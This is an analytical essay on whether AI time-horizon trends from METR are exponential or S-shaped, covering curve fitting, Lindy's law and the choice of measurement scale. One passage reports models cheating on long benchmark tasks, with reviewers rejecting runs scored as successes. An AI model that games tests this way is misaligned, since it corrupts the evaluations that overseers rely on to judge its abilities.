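The listed times for long tasks could well be wrong. METR counts only successful attempts, and slower people may be more likely to give up on a long task, which would make the recorded times too short. Most of the long tasks have estimates instead of timings, and these could be wrong in either direction. If the estimates are too long, so that a tenfold increase in listed time is really only fivefold, the doubling time would be about 187 days instead of 131, and the growth would still be exponential.

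An error would have to be far larger to account for most of the growth. On the revised tasks, the horizon grew 91-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. If the real increase were only fivefold, METR would need to have overstated the times of its five-hour tasks about 18 times as much as those of its four-minute tasks. Witkin's criticism of the sample is a good reason to distrust the exact hours and days, but it doesn't make an error of that size likely.

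## Can the data tell an exponential from the start of an S-curve?

METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, as exponential growth would. But the early part of a logistic curve is also almost straight on that axis, so someone who expects AI to level off soon can accept all of METR's data points and fit a logistic curve to them.

### Fitting the curves

To fit an exponential, an analyst takes the logarithm of each measurement and finds the straight line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points:

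ln h = b₀ + b₁ × t

Here h is the horizon and t is the model's release date. The line has only two unknowns, and a standard formula gives both. The doubling time is 0.693/b₁. METR fits its trend this way.

A logistic curve has three unknowns, the ceiling K, the date t₀ of the inflection point and the early growth rate r:

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

No formula gives the best values directly unless the analyst already knows K. The usual method is nonlinear least squares. A computer starts from a guess at the three values, adds up the squared errors, adjusts all three values slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats until the total stops falling.

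The ceiling is the hardest of the three to estimate. Suppose a quantity measures 10 at the start and 20 after a year. The third measurement, after two years, then determines the ceiling:

| Third measurement | Ceiling of the curve through all three |
|---|---|
| 36 | 100 |
| 38 | 200 |
| 39 | 400 |
| 40 | none (exponential growth) |
| 41 | none (faster than exponential) |

A 5% error in one measurement can determine whether the fitted curve has a ceiling of 200 or no ceiling. METR says it did not fit a logistic curve to its own data partly because small differences in the early part of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

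METR's other reason, that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing, is weaker. When a logistic curve reaches a fifth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 20% lower than at the start. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that quotes METR's data file, gives the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. A 20% slowdown could easily go undetected within an interval that wide, and a curve at that point would still reach half its ceiling in well under a year.

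### Which measurements count

Analysts must also choose whether to minimise errors in the horizons themselves (raw errors) or in their logarithms. The choice matters a great deal when measurements differ as much as METR's. According to a review of METR's paper on the blog emptysqua.re, GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. GPT-5's was originally 2 hours 17 minutes.

Suppose a curve is 20% too low for both GPT-2 and GPT-5. The logarithmic errors are equal, but the raw errors are 0.4 seconds for GPT-2 and 27 minutes for GPT-5. After squaring, GPT-5's error counts about 17 million times as much. A fit to raw horizons therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models, while a fit to logarithms gives a model from 2019 as much influence as one from last month.

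The logarithms are the better choice for time horizons. Least squares works best when all the measurements are about equally uncertain, and METR's are about equally uncertain in relative terms. Its 95% interval covered a factor of about four both for GPT-4, whose horizon was a few minutes, and for GPT-5, whose horizon was a few hours.

A good fit on the logarithmic scale doesn't establish that growth is exponential. METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its line, meaning the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms. A straight line can fit data from a logistic curve even better. For example, a line fitted to the logarithms of fifteen values from a perfect logistic curve, spaced one early doubling time apart and ending two doubling times after the inflection point, has an R² of 0.988. By the last of those values, the curve is at 80% of its ceiling and growing at a fifth of its early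 rate.

R² is so high because the bend at the end is a small part of the variation in values that rise more than 3,000-fold. The individual errors still follow a pattern, with the points at both ends below the line and those in the middle above it. In real data, noise can hide that pattern.

### One doubling behind

Simple algebra shows how little a logistic curve differs from an exponential before it flattens. If q stands for e^(−r(t − t₀)) in the logistic formula above, then h = K/(1 + q) and 1 − h/K = q/(1 + q). Dividing the first by the second gives K/q, which grows exponentially at the early rate r. Call this exponential E. Then:

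h = E × (1 − h/K)

A logistic curve equals its early exponential multiplied by the share of the ceiling that remains. When the curve reaches half its ceiling, it is half as high as the exponential, or one doubling behind. The last column of the table uses METR's doubling time of 129 days.

| Share of ceiling reached | Share of the early exponential | Doublings behind | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
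| 10% | 90% | 0.15 | 20 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.42 | 54 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 129 |
| 75% | 25% | 2 | 258 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.3 | 429 |

If the logistic curve's ceiling were 40 hours, the exponential would reach 20 hours about four months before the logistic curve did. But the exponential would pass 160 hours within thirteen months of reaching 20, while the logistic curve would never reach 40.

In practice the visible gap is smaller than one doubling. Analysts don't know the early exponential, so they fit a line to all the points, and the last few pull it down. If thirteen evenly spaced values from a perfect logistic curve end at the inflection point, the last one is about 0.47 doublings, or 28%, below the fitted line.

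METR's 95% interval for a single recent model's horizon usually spans at least two doublings. Some of this uncertainty comes from errors that shift all the horizons by the same factor, which don't change the curve's shape. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

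An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it could create a bend in the curve or hide one. ErnestScribbler suggests that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which would produce such an error, and the published data can't rule this out.

Cheating by models also affects the longest tasks most. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures and 71 hours when it excluded them. The difference is 2.7 doublings, and METR considered neither number robust. One such model at the end of the chart could make the trend appear to flatten or speed up, depending on the scoring rule.

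### Forecasting an epidemic's peak

Epidemics are the standard example of growth that must eventually slow down, and scientists understand their causes far better than those of AI progress. Even so, researchers could not tell from early COVID-19 data when the number of cases would peak. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's daily count of active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model matched those four weeks well, but its 95% range for the following weeks ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially at a slower rate.

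They estimated a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak at all. Cases peaked around 18 April, but this doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated an artificial epidemic from their own model, with no noise and no missing cases, and then fitted the model to the epidemic's growing phase. Widely different futures were still compatible with the data. They had chosen parameter values for which the lockdown could not stop the spread, yet the fit gave a 3% chance that it would. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range of possible futures.

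The difficulty comes from a threshold. In the model, people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another, and the balance between the two rates determines whether each infected person eventually infects more or fewer than one other. Growth slows in both cases. With the typical values the researchers fitted for Spain, active cases double every 1.7 days at first and every 31 days once the lockdown has taken full effect. Growth is then still exponential, and cases would keep rising until the virus began to run out of people to infect.

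Castro and colleagues point out that a logistic curve cannot represent growth that slows but never levels off, because once the curve starts to bend, it must go on to flatten. An analyst who fits one to a slowdown has assumed a plateau before looking at the data. The doubling time of an AI trend could lengthen from four months to ten, for example, and growth could continue at that slower rate for years.

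### A fitted plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the raw time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as the frontier at their release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by this estimate the steepest growth was already over.

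The logistic curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes in the horizons (average squared error 27), compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential (average squared error 340).

This is much weaker evidence than it looks. The logistic curve has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithms. The early models also barely affect the result. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of zero would add less than 0.0001 to the average, while missing a single recent model by 71 minutes would be enough to produce METR's entire average of 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

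They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, an AI system's horizon is a product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a language model can do without reasoning step by step, and "reasoning" is the improvement from training it to do so, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own logistic curve, weighted by γ₁ for base and γ₂ for reasoning. On this account, base ability was levelling off when reasoning training began, and the gains from reasoning kept total ability rising. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

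Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version that multiplies several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point, more slowly as successive curves level off, and hardly at all after the last. Growth then continues only if someone makes a new breakthrough. This is a version of Kurzweil's chain of S-curves without the guarantee that another curve will follow.

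The growth rate can only fall in that simplified product, but METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2023. The fitted model can allow for this speedup because its reasoning term starts near zero and then grows quickly.

The two-stage model had an average squared error of 204. When Ge and colleagues replaced its logistic curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875, which they take as support for the logistic version. But the exponential version includes METR's single exponential as a special case (γ₂ = 0), so its error could not have been larger than METR's if both fits had minimised raw errors. It was eight times as large. Ge and colleagues had instead fitted the two-stage models to the AI systems' success rates on individual tasks, so such large differences come partly from the fitting method and are weak evidence of which shape is right.

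Ge and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their analysis. They measured all the errors on the same data they fitted the curves to, because 15 models are too few to set some aside for testing. Nobody has tested the assumption that the two abilities multiply, and the model leaves out many other causes of progress. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are, rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own.

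Their first curve nevertheless implies a ceiling, since a logistic curve is at half its ceiling on the inflection date. According to tdo, METR's horizons for the frontier models released before and after that date were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, in July. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

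One measurement had already exceeded this before the paper appeared. In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same original tasks. The Decoder reported an upper limit of more than 20 hours, but METR thought that was probably noise. The paper's 15 models do not include Opus 4.5.

METR measured later models on a revised set of tasks. That revision raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, and raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives about 5.2 hours. The horizons in the table are METR's figures, as listed by Metavert.

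| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Horizon divided by adjusted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 1.1 |
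| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 3.3 |

OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the day the paper came out, and FAI wrote that these effectively debunked it "in real time". The measurements were not conclusive until later. The bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is almost exactly at the adjusted ceiling, and four other models in the table are within about 25% of it. Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, is the first model whose whole interval is clearly above the ceiling. According to Faisal, the longest horizon was about a working week by November, which is roughly eight times the adjusted ceiling.

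The first curve's forecast has therefore failed. The two-stage model is harder to judge, because it stays close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Its reasoning term was at half its ceiling on 6 June 2026, so it could at most double after that, and its base ability also had less than one doubling left. Together they allow less than two doublings after 6 June. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, they will have doubled twice by about January 2027, which is more than the model allows.

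Neither result rules out an S-curve with a higher ceiling. Someone could fit a new logistic curve to the 2026 data and find an inflection point in the recent past. Like the earlier fit, it could turn out to be wrong in 2027, but it could also turn out to be right.

### A default for how long trends last

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to such forecasts in May 2026. He ranks Ge and colleagues first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" (a sigmoid is an S-curve), ahead of the solar forecasts described earlier and United Nations projections that repeatedly predicted falling birth rates would level off. He agrees that everything levels off eventually, but sees no reason for it to do so just when somebody is analysing it.

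His list contains only failed forecasts of a plateau, so it can't show how often such forecasts come true. It is also a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who presented their curve as a plausible alternative. But he goes on to ask what someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend should expect, which is still a useful question.

His answer is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He illustrates it with two geysers. If a sign says that one last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor should not expect it to erupt in the next hour. If the other last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

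The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Let T be the time the trend has lasted so far and s the number of years ahead. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend ends within s years only if that share is already greater than T/(T + s), so:

chance of ending within s years = s / (T + s)

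For the second geyser, this gives 60/70, or 86%, for an eruption within the hour. For the first it gives about one in 900 million. Alexander dates the present era of AI to 2019, so T is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% when s equals T, which puts the median end in 2033. (The rule gives a median only. The average remaining life under this formula is infinite.)

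The 22% depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Start of the trend | Years up to May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Even chance of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019, his choice | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| Early 2023, when METR's faster trend begins | 3.3 | 38% | 2029 |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 1.7 | 54% | early 2028 |

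Alexander says that a trend's age should be measured from when it last changed shape. If horizons began doubling faster in 2023 or 2024, the lower rows describe the current rate of growth, and his 22% describes the whole period of rapid improvement. Someone could therefore accept his rule and still expect the present doubling time to change by 2029. The rule also can't be used to predict whether growth would slow down, stop or speed up.

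The result also depends on the distribution of lifetimes. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, under which a few trends last far longer than the rest, and says he doesn't know what this would mean for AI. His figure corresponds to an exponent of 1. The chance that a trend ends within two years is 40% with an exponent of 2, which makes very long trends rarer, and 12% with an exponent of one half.

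People also may not look at trends at random moments, since they tend to start arguing about a trend after it has become conspicuous. METR's chart became public in March 2025, and few people would have debated it if the growth had stopped in 2022. If May 2026 is a random moment only within the time since the chart appeared, then T is about 1.2 years and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 63%.

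The rule should be right on average over many trends and many moments, but it can be far off in any single case. In early 2020, one year into the AI trend, it would have given a 67% chance that the trend would end within two years. In 1939, when the speed record for piston-engined aircraft had been growing for 34 years, it would have given a 6% chance that the growth would end within two years. The growth was ending then, and an engineer who knew how propellers behave near the speed of sound had good reason to expect it.

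Alexander would probably agree about the engineer. He thinks it is best to understand the process behind a trend, and offers Lindy's law only for people who don't. He argues that anyone who forecasts a plateau should either explain how their model of AI progress differs from existing ones or say why they reject Lindy's law as the default. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who forecasts ten more years of exponential growth, since the default gives that only a 41% chance.

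### Telling the curves apart

The two curves separate quickly once growth has passed the inflection point. The logistic curve is one doubling behind the exponential at the inflection point, 1.6 doublings behind after one more early doubling time, and 2.3 behind after two, which is a fivefold difference. With a doubling time of 129 days, two doubling times take about eight and a half months, so a forecaster who correctly identified an inflection point could be proved right within a year.

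But forecasters have to publish the curve, including its ceiling, before the new data arrive, because anyone who refits a logistic curve every few months can raise the ceiling each time and never be clearly wrong. Ge and colleagues, who published their code, call for this kind of test on later data. The test also requires comparable measurements, but METR's task set changed twice in 2026, and only 5 of the 228 tasks in the revised set take people 16 hours or longer. If METR ran a few older models on each new set, as it did in January, forecasters could convert an old ceiling to the new scale, as with the 5.2 hours above.

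Knowing the ceiling in advance helps even more. If the ceiling K is known, an analyst can fit a logistic curve as easily as an exponential, because on a logistic curve the logarithm of h/(K − h) rises in a straight line, which has only two unknowns. The share of households that own a telephone cannot exceed 100%, and an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are. Nobody has found a comparable limit on the length of task that an AI model can complete. Limits on money, chips and electricity suggest roughly when progress might slow, but they don't give a maximum horizon.

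A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can still predict a slowdown from the cause of the growth. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024, and more recently about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision, attributes this speed-up to developers using much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of total computing power, so it could grow faster than the total until it became a large part. The post therefore predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

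This would be slower growth without a plateau, as in the locked-down epidemic, but a logistic fit would wrongly show a plateau. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. The slowdown had therefore not appeared in METR's results by November 2026, but the forecast has another year to run.

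## Is AI capability a quantity that can double?

Whether growth looks exponential depends on the units, and the two best-known scales for AI capability show different patterns. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially over the same period.

Yet the two scales largely agree about the models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the method behind the ECI, compares models' capability scores with the logarithms of their time horizons. The points lie close to a straight line (R² = 0.85), which gives this formula:

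horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is a model's capability on the paper's original scale, and the horizon doubles each time C rises by about 0.19. On the scale that Epoch AI now uses, a doubling corresponded to about 5 points when the index began. If capability rises 14 points a year, the horizon therefore doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which matches METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023.

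The table uses the formula to place five models on both scales.

| Model | Capability C | Distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 covered, in C | Horizon from the formula | Distance covered, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 0% | 4 minutes | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 16% | 7 minutes | 2% |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 53% | 30 minutes | 15% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 87% | 108 minutes | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 100% | 181 minutes | 100% |

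The models appear in the same order on both charts, but o1-mini is just over halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on one and less than a sixth of the way on the other. The researcher Gregory Lewis, who discussed this puzzle in August 2026, concludes that the charts differ only in their vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale. They show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not whether the gap was a second or a minute. Any other labels that kept the order would carry the same information.

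Celsius is an interval scale, which has equal units but an arbitrary zero. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both are rises of 18 degrees. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same change is from 50 to 68 degrees, an increase of 36%.

Length is measured on a ratio scale because it has a true zero as well as equal units. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, even when both are measured in feet.

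Exponential growth means that a quantity is multiplied by the same factor in equal periods of time, so measuring it requires a ratio scale. Saying that growth is linear or speeding up involves comparing differences, which requires at least an interval scale. An ordinal scale is enough to say that this year's best model is better than last year's.

The same number can measure one thing on a ratio scale and another only on an ordinal scale. A student who answers 60 questions correctly has answered twice as many as a student who answers 30. The first student probably knows more mathematics, but not necessarily twice as much.

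### Percentage scores

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model gets right, which can't exceed 100. Epoch AI lists the first version of GPT-4 at 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and at 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. A later model could in principle score almost a hundred times as high on OTIS Mock AIME, but at most a tenth higher on GSM8K.

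The size of an improvement depends on the test. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the score on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 7% to 87%, about 12-fold. On FrontierMath, which has harder problems, it rose from 1% to 25%, or 25-fold.

Some people fit exponentials to percentages, even though these percentages cannot exceed 100%. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines four such charts by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. One shows how often AI matches or beats human experts on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. The fitted curve doubled every 237 days and was at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April.

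The percentage of correct answers on a fixed test would usually follow an S-curve even if ability rose at a steady pace forever, because few questions are within reach at first and few are left at the end. The post concludes that the charts are evidence of logistic, slowing progress, but the ceiling comes from the test. A score flattening near 100% is therefore no better evidence that AI is slowing down than the exponential fit was that it was speeding up.

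The steepness of the S-curve depends on which questions are chosen. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a test whose 1,000 questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level but can't detect them elsewhere. Scores on such a test jump when models reach that level. This may partly explain the jump on FrontierMath's hardest tier, where scores rose from below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 88% for Claude Fable 5 within months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

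In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob thinks benchmark scores can be used to rank models loosely and to record milestones, but not to judge how fast AI is progressing. For example, FrontierMath had 300 problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. The model might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have acquired one skill that 60 similar problems required.

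Averaging many tests doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to choose the tests and their weights. In September 2026 the company Artificial Analysis revised its index of AI models twice in a week, dropping a test that had become too easy and adding new ones. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 before the changes and by 57 to 55 after the first, and that the two tied at 53 after the second.

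### Win rates and Elo scores

Win rates have more natural units. Chess players' Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another, and some AI rankings apply the same method to users' votes between two models' answers. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

GPT-6 Astra had 1,797 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 1,762 on an Elo ranking for web development, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. A 35-point lead means Astra should win about 55% of the votes between the two. Adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change any predictions, so Elo is an interval scale.

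An Elo rating R can be converted into a ratio scale by defining a player's strength as S = 10^(R/400). The odds that A beats B are then S_A/S_B, and a strength of zero means losing to everyone. Gaining about 120 Elo points doubles a player's strength, and so doubles their odds against every opponent. If the best model gained 120 points every year, its rating would grow linearly and its strength exponentially, and both descriptions would be correct. Similarly, linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

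The odds of winning double here, but they can be very different from how much better the winner is. Lewis gives the example of two job applicants, one of whom is 10% more productive. An employer who can reliably detect differences of 1% will almost always choose the more productive applicant, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. The odds differ greatly between the two employers, though the applicants' productivity is unchanged.

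### How the ECI gets its units

Epoch AI constructs the ECI much as a chess federation constructs ratings, except that the models play against benchmarks instead of one another:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α is high when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard. A computer fits all the C, D and α values together so that the formula matches the real scores as closely as possible. The Rosetta Stone paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark connect the two, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

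The method is close to the item-response theory that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford University text, criticises AI benchmarks for usually lacking such a theory of measurement.

The data don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The paper fixed the scale by giving a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI later rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

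Whether the ECI is even an interval scale depends on the curve σ. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an increase from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88% counts as one unit of capability. These steps are equal because the researchers chose that curve. Lewis notes that they also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about equally well. The overall trend would probably look much the same with either, but the distance between two particular models could change.

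A larger change in the scale would make no difference to the fit at all. If K stands for e^C and E for e^D, the formula becomes:

expected score = K^α / (K^α + E^α)

The two versions predict identical scores, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. But the paper found that C had risen by about 0.55 a year for the best models, and at that rate K doubles about every 15 months. Even this doubling time depends on the researchers' arbitrary choice to give WinoGrande a slope of 1. If they had given that slope to a benchmark twice as steep, K would double every seven and a half months.

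Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear and says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. It adds that other quantities, such as the time horizon, don't have to be linear in ECI points.

We can at least check how impressive a gain is against people's opinions, and an early check went badly. Lewis points out that on the paper's scores, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. The researchers suggested that this was because the data on early models were sparse, or because so many models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5 that people hardly noticed the total change. Either explanation could be right, but if surprising results only ever lead to doubts about the data or about people's impressions, the claim of linearity is a convention rather than a finding.

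Treating capability as linear in ECI points is a reasonable convention. Lewis accepts that capability is closer to linear in ECI points than in, say, their 250th power, but he denies that it is close enough to linear for the distances between models to be meaningful.

### Lewis's argument about time horizons

A time horizon can double because it has a true zero and a familiar unit. A four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour task, and Vaintrob exempts time horizons from most of her criticism for this reason. Lewis asks whether a model whose horizon has doubled is twice as capable, and thinks the exponential trend may come from the way human working time increases with task difficulty.

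He starts from the raw score, the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes. This score has risen roughly in a straight line, which became steeper in about 2024. Each gain of 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

The spacing of the tasks explains that figure. They take people from a couple of seconds to about 30 hours, a range of nearly 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, and a model that doubled its horizon would complete about another 6% of the tasks. So a model that scores 70% has a horizon about ten times as long as one that scores 50%. Lewis doubts that anyone would call a programmer who scored 70% ten times as good as one who scored 50%.

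This does not mean METR built the exponential into its results. If the models had gained fewer points each year, or none, the horizons would have grown more slowly or stopped growing. The regular improvement is a fact about AI, but the data do not determine whether to describe it as steady or exponential.

Lewis then offers a reason why human times would behave this way:

time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

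In one model, each extra unit of difficulty makes a task take ten times as long, and each extra unit of ability lets a person finish in a tenth of the time. An adult can recall the answer to a multiplication that a child must work out, but might need weeks of study to answer a question from a doctoral exam. Psychologists often use such models for test times, because the times tend to differ by multiples. METR's data also fit the pattern, since the staff who maintained its code were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors on the same problems. If the difficulty of the tasks AI systems can master rises at a steady pace, their time horizons will grow exponentially, because the time humans need grows exponentially with difficulty.

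Lewis's formula can be rewritten just as the ECI's could. If we call 10^difficulty the "size" of a task and 10^ability a person's "speed", the formula becomes time = size / speed. A person who is twice as fast then takes half the time, and steady progress in Lewis's units is exponential progress in speed. The timing data fit both versions equally well, and Lewis agrees that the choice between them is a matter of interpretation. His formula therefore shows that progress can be described as linear, but not that this is the right description.

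His other argument appeals to what people would be willing to say about particular models. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

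These two models are a shaky example. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that excluding publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. That would make it about 430 minutes, and the gain would be less than half the previous total. Lewis himself notes that the gain in the 80% horizon was only about 40% of the previous total.

The argument works for other pairs too, because in any exponential the latest doubling adds more than all the earlier growth together, as on the chessboard. Lewis also finds that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than everything up to Opus 4.1. Anyone who finds it absurd that a routine update outweighs the whole earlier history of AI must reject the idea that capability is proportional to minutes.

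The latest doubling of transistor density added more transistors than all the earlier ones combined, and nobody finds this absurd, because transistors can be counted. The conclusion about Opus seems absurd only because we have some prior sense of how capable the models are, and that sense could be distorted. People perceive loudness and brightness roughly on a logarithmic scale, and Lewis concedes that they may perceive ability that way too. His example is therefore good evidence about how people use the word "capable", but much weaker evidence about anything else.

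### Why minutes may still be the right unit

Employers pay for most labour by time, so a task that takes twice as long usually costs about twice as much. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour, meaning steps that must follow one another, that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A doubling of the horizon therefore has an economic meaning whether or not the model is twice as clever. Lewis grants that this isn't a crazy idea, but thinks it helps only a little, because longer horizons don't correspond neatly to economic usefulness.

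The horizon works less well as a measure of total value. A company can already run many copies of a model with a one-hour horizon, so a two-hour horizon mainly helps with work that can't be divided into one-hour pieces. OpenAI found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming, did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR says that doubling the horizon "does not double the degree of automation". Even if the AI needs help half as often, each remaining failure may be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

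A time horizon also applies to only one kind of work. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for its software tasks, and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These horizons could all double at the same rate, but a model would still need a separate number for each kind of work to describe what it can do.

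Forecasters reply instead that they need a stable relation, not a true unit. A cook whose thermometer has unevenly spaced marks can still learn that sugar syrup is ready at the seventh mark, and be right every time. In a comment on Vaintrob's post, a reader asks for a counterexample in which someone warped a scale to make a trend straight and the line then failed to predict.

The Rosetta Stone paper contains a partial hindcast. It fits a line to the capability scores of models released before September 2024, and that line slightly underestimates the next year's progress. The paper attributes this to the arrival of reasoning models. That was a change in how developers build AI, and it would have thrown off a forecast in any units. Forecasters must still choose a scale, because a straight line through time horizons in minutes would predict far slower growth than a line through their logarithms.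 But they can use hindcasts to make that choice without deciding what capability really is.

This reply is strong for predictions about the measured quantity itself, such as the next model's horizon on METR's current tasks. It is weaker when the test keeps changing. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are difficult but not impossible for current models, so the relation between scores and dates depends partly on their choices, which may not be consistent.

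### Which claims survive a change of scale

If we accepted only the ranking of models by capability, we could stretch or compress the capability axis in any way that kept better models above worse ones. Some common claims about progress would still hold, but others would lose their meaning.

| Claim | Scale of capability it needs |
|---|---|
| This year's best model is more capable than last year's | Ordinal |
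| Open models reach the level of the best closed models some months later | Ordinal |
| A new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute | Ordinal |
| The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Interval |
| AI is halfway from GPT-4 to human level | Interval |
| Capability is growing linearly, or its growth is speeding up | Interval |
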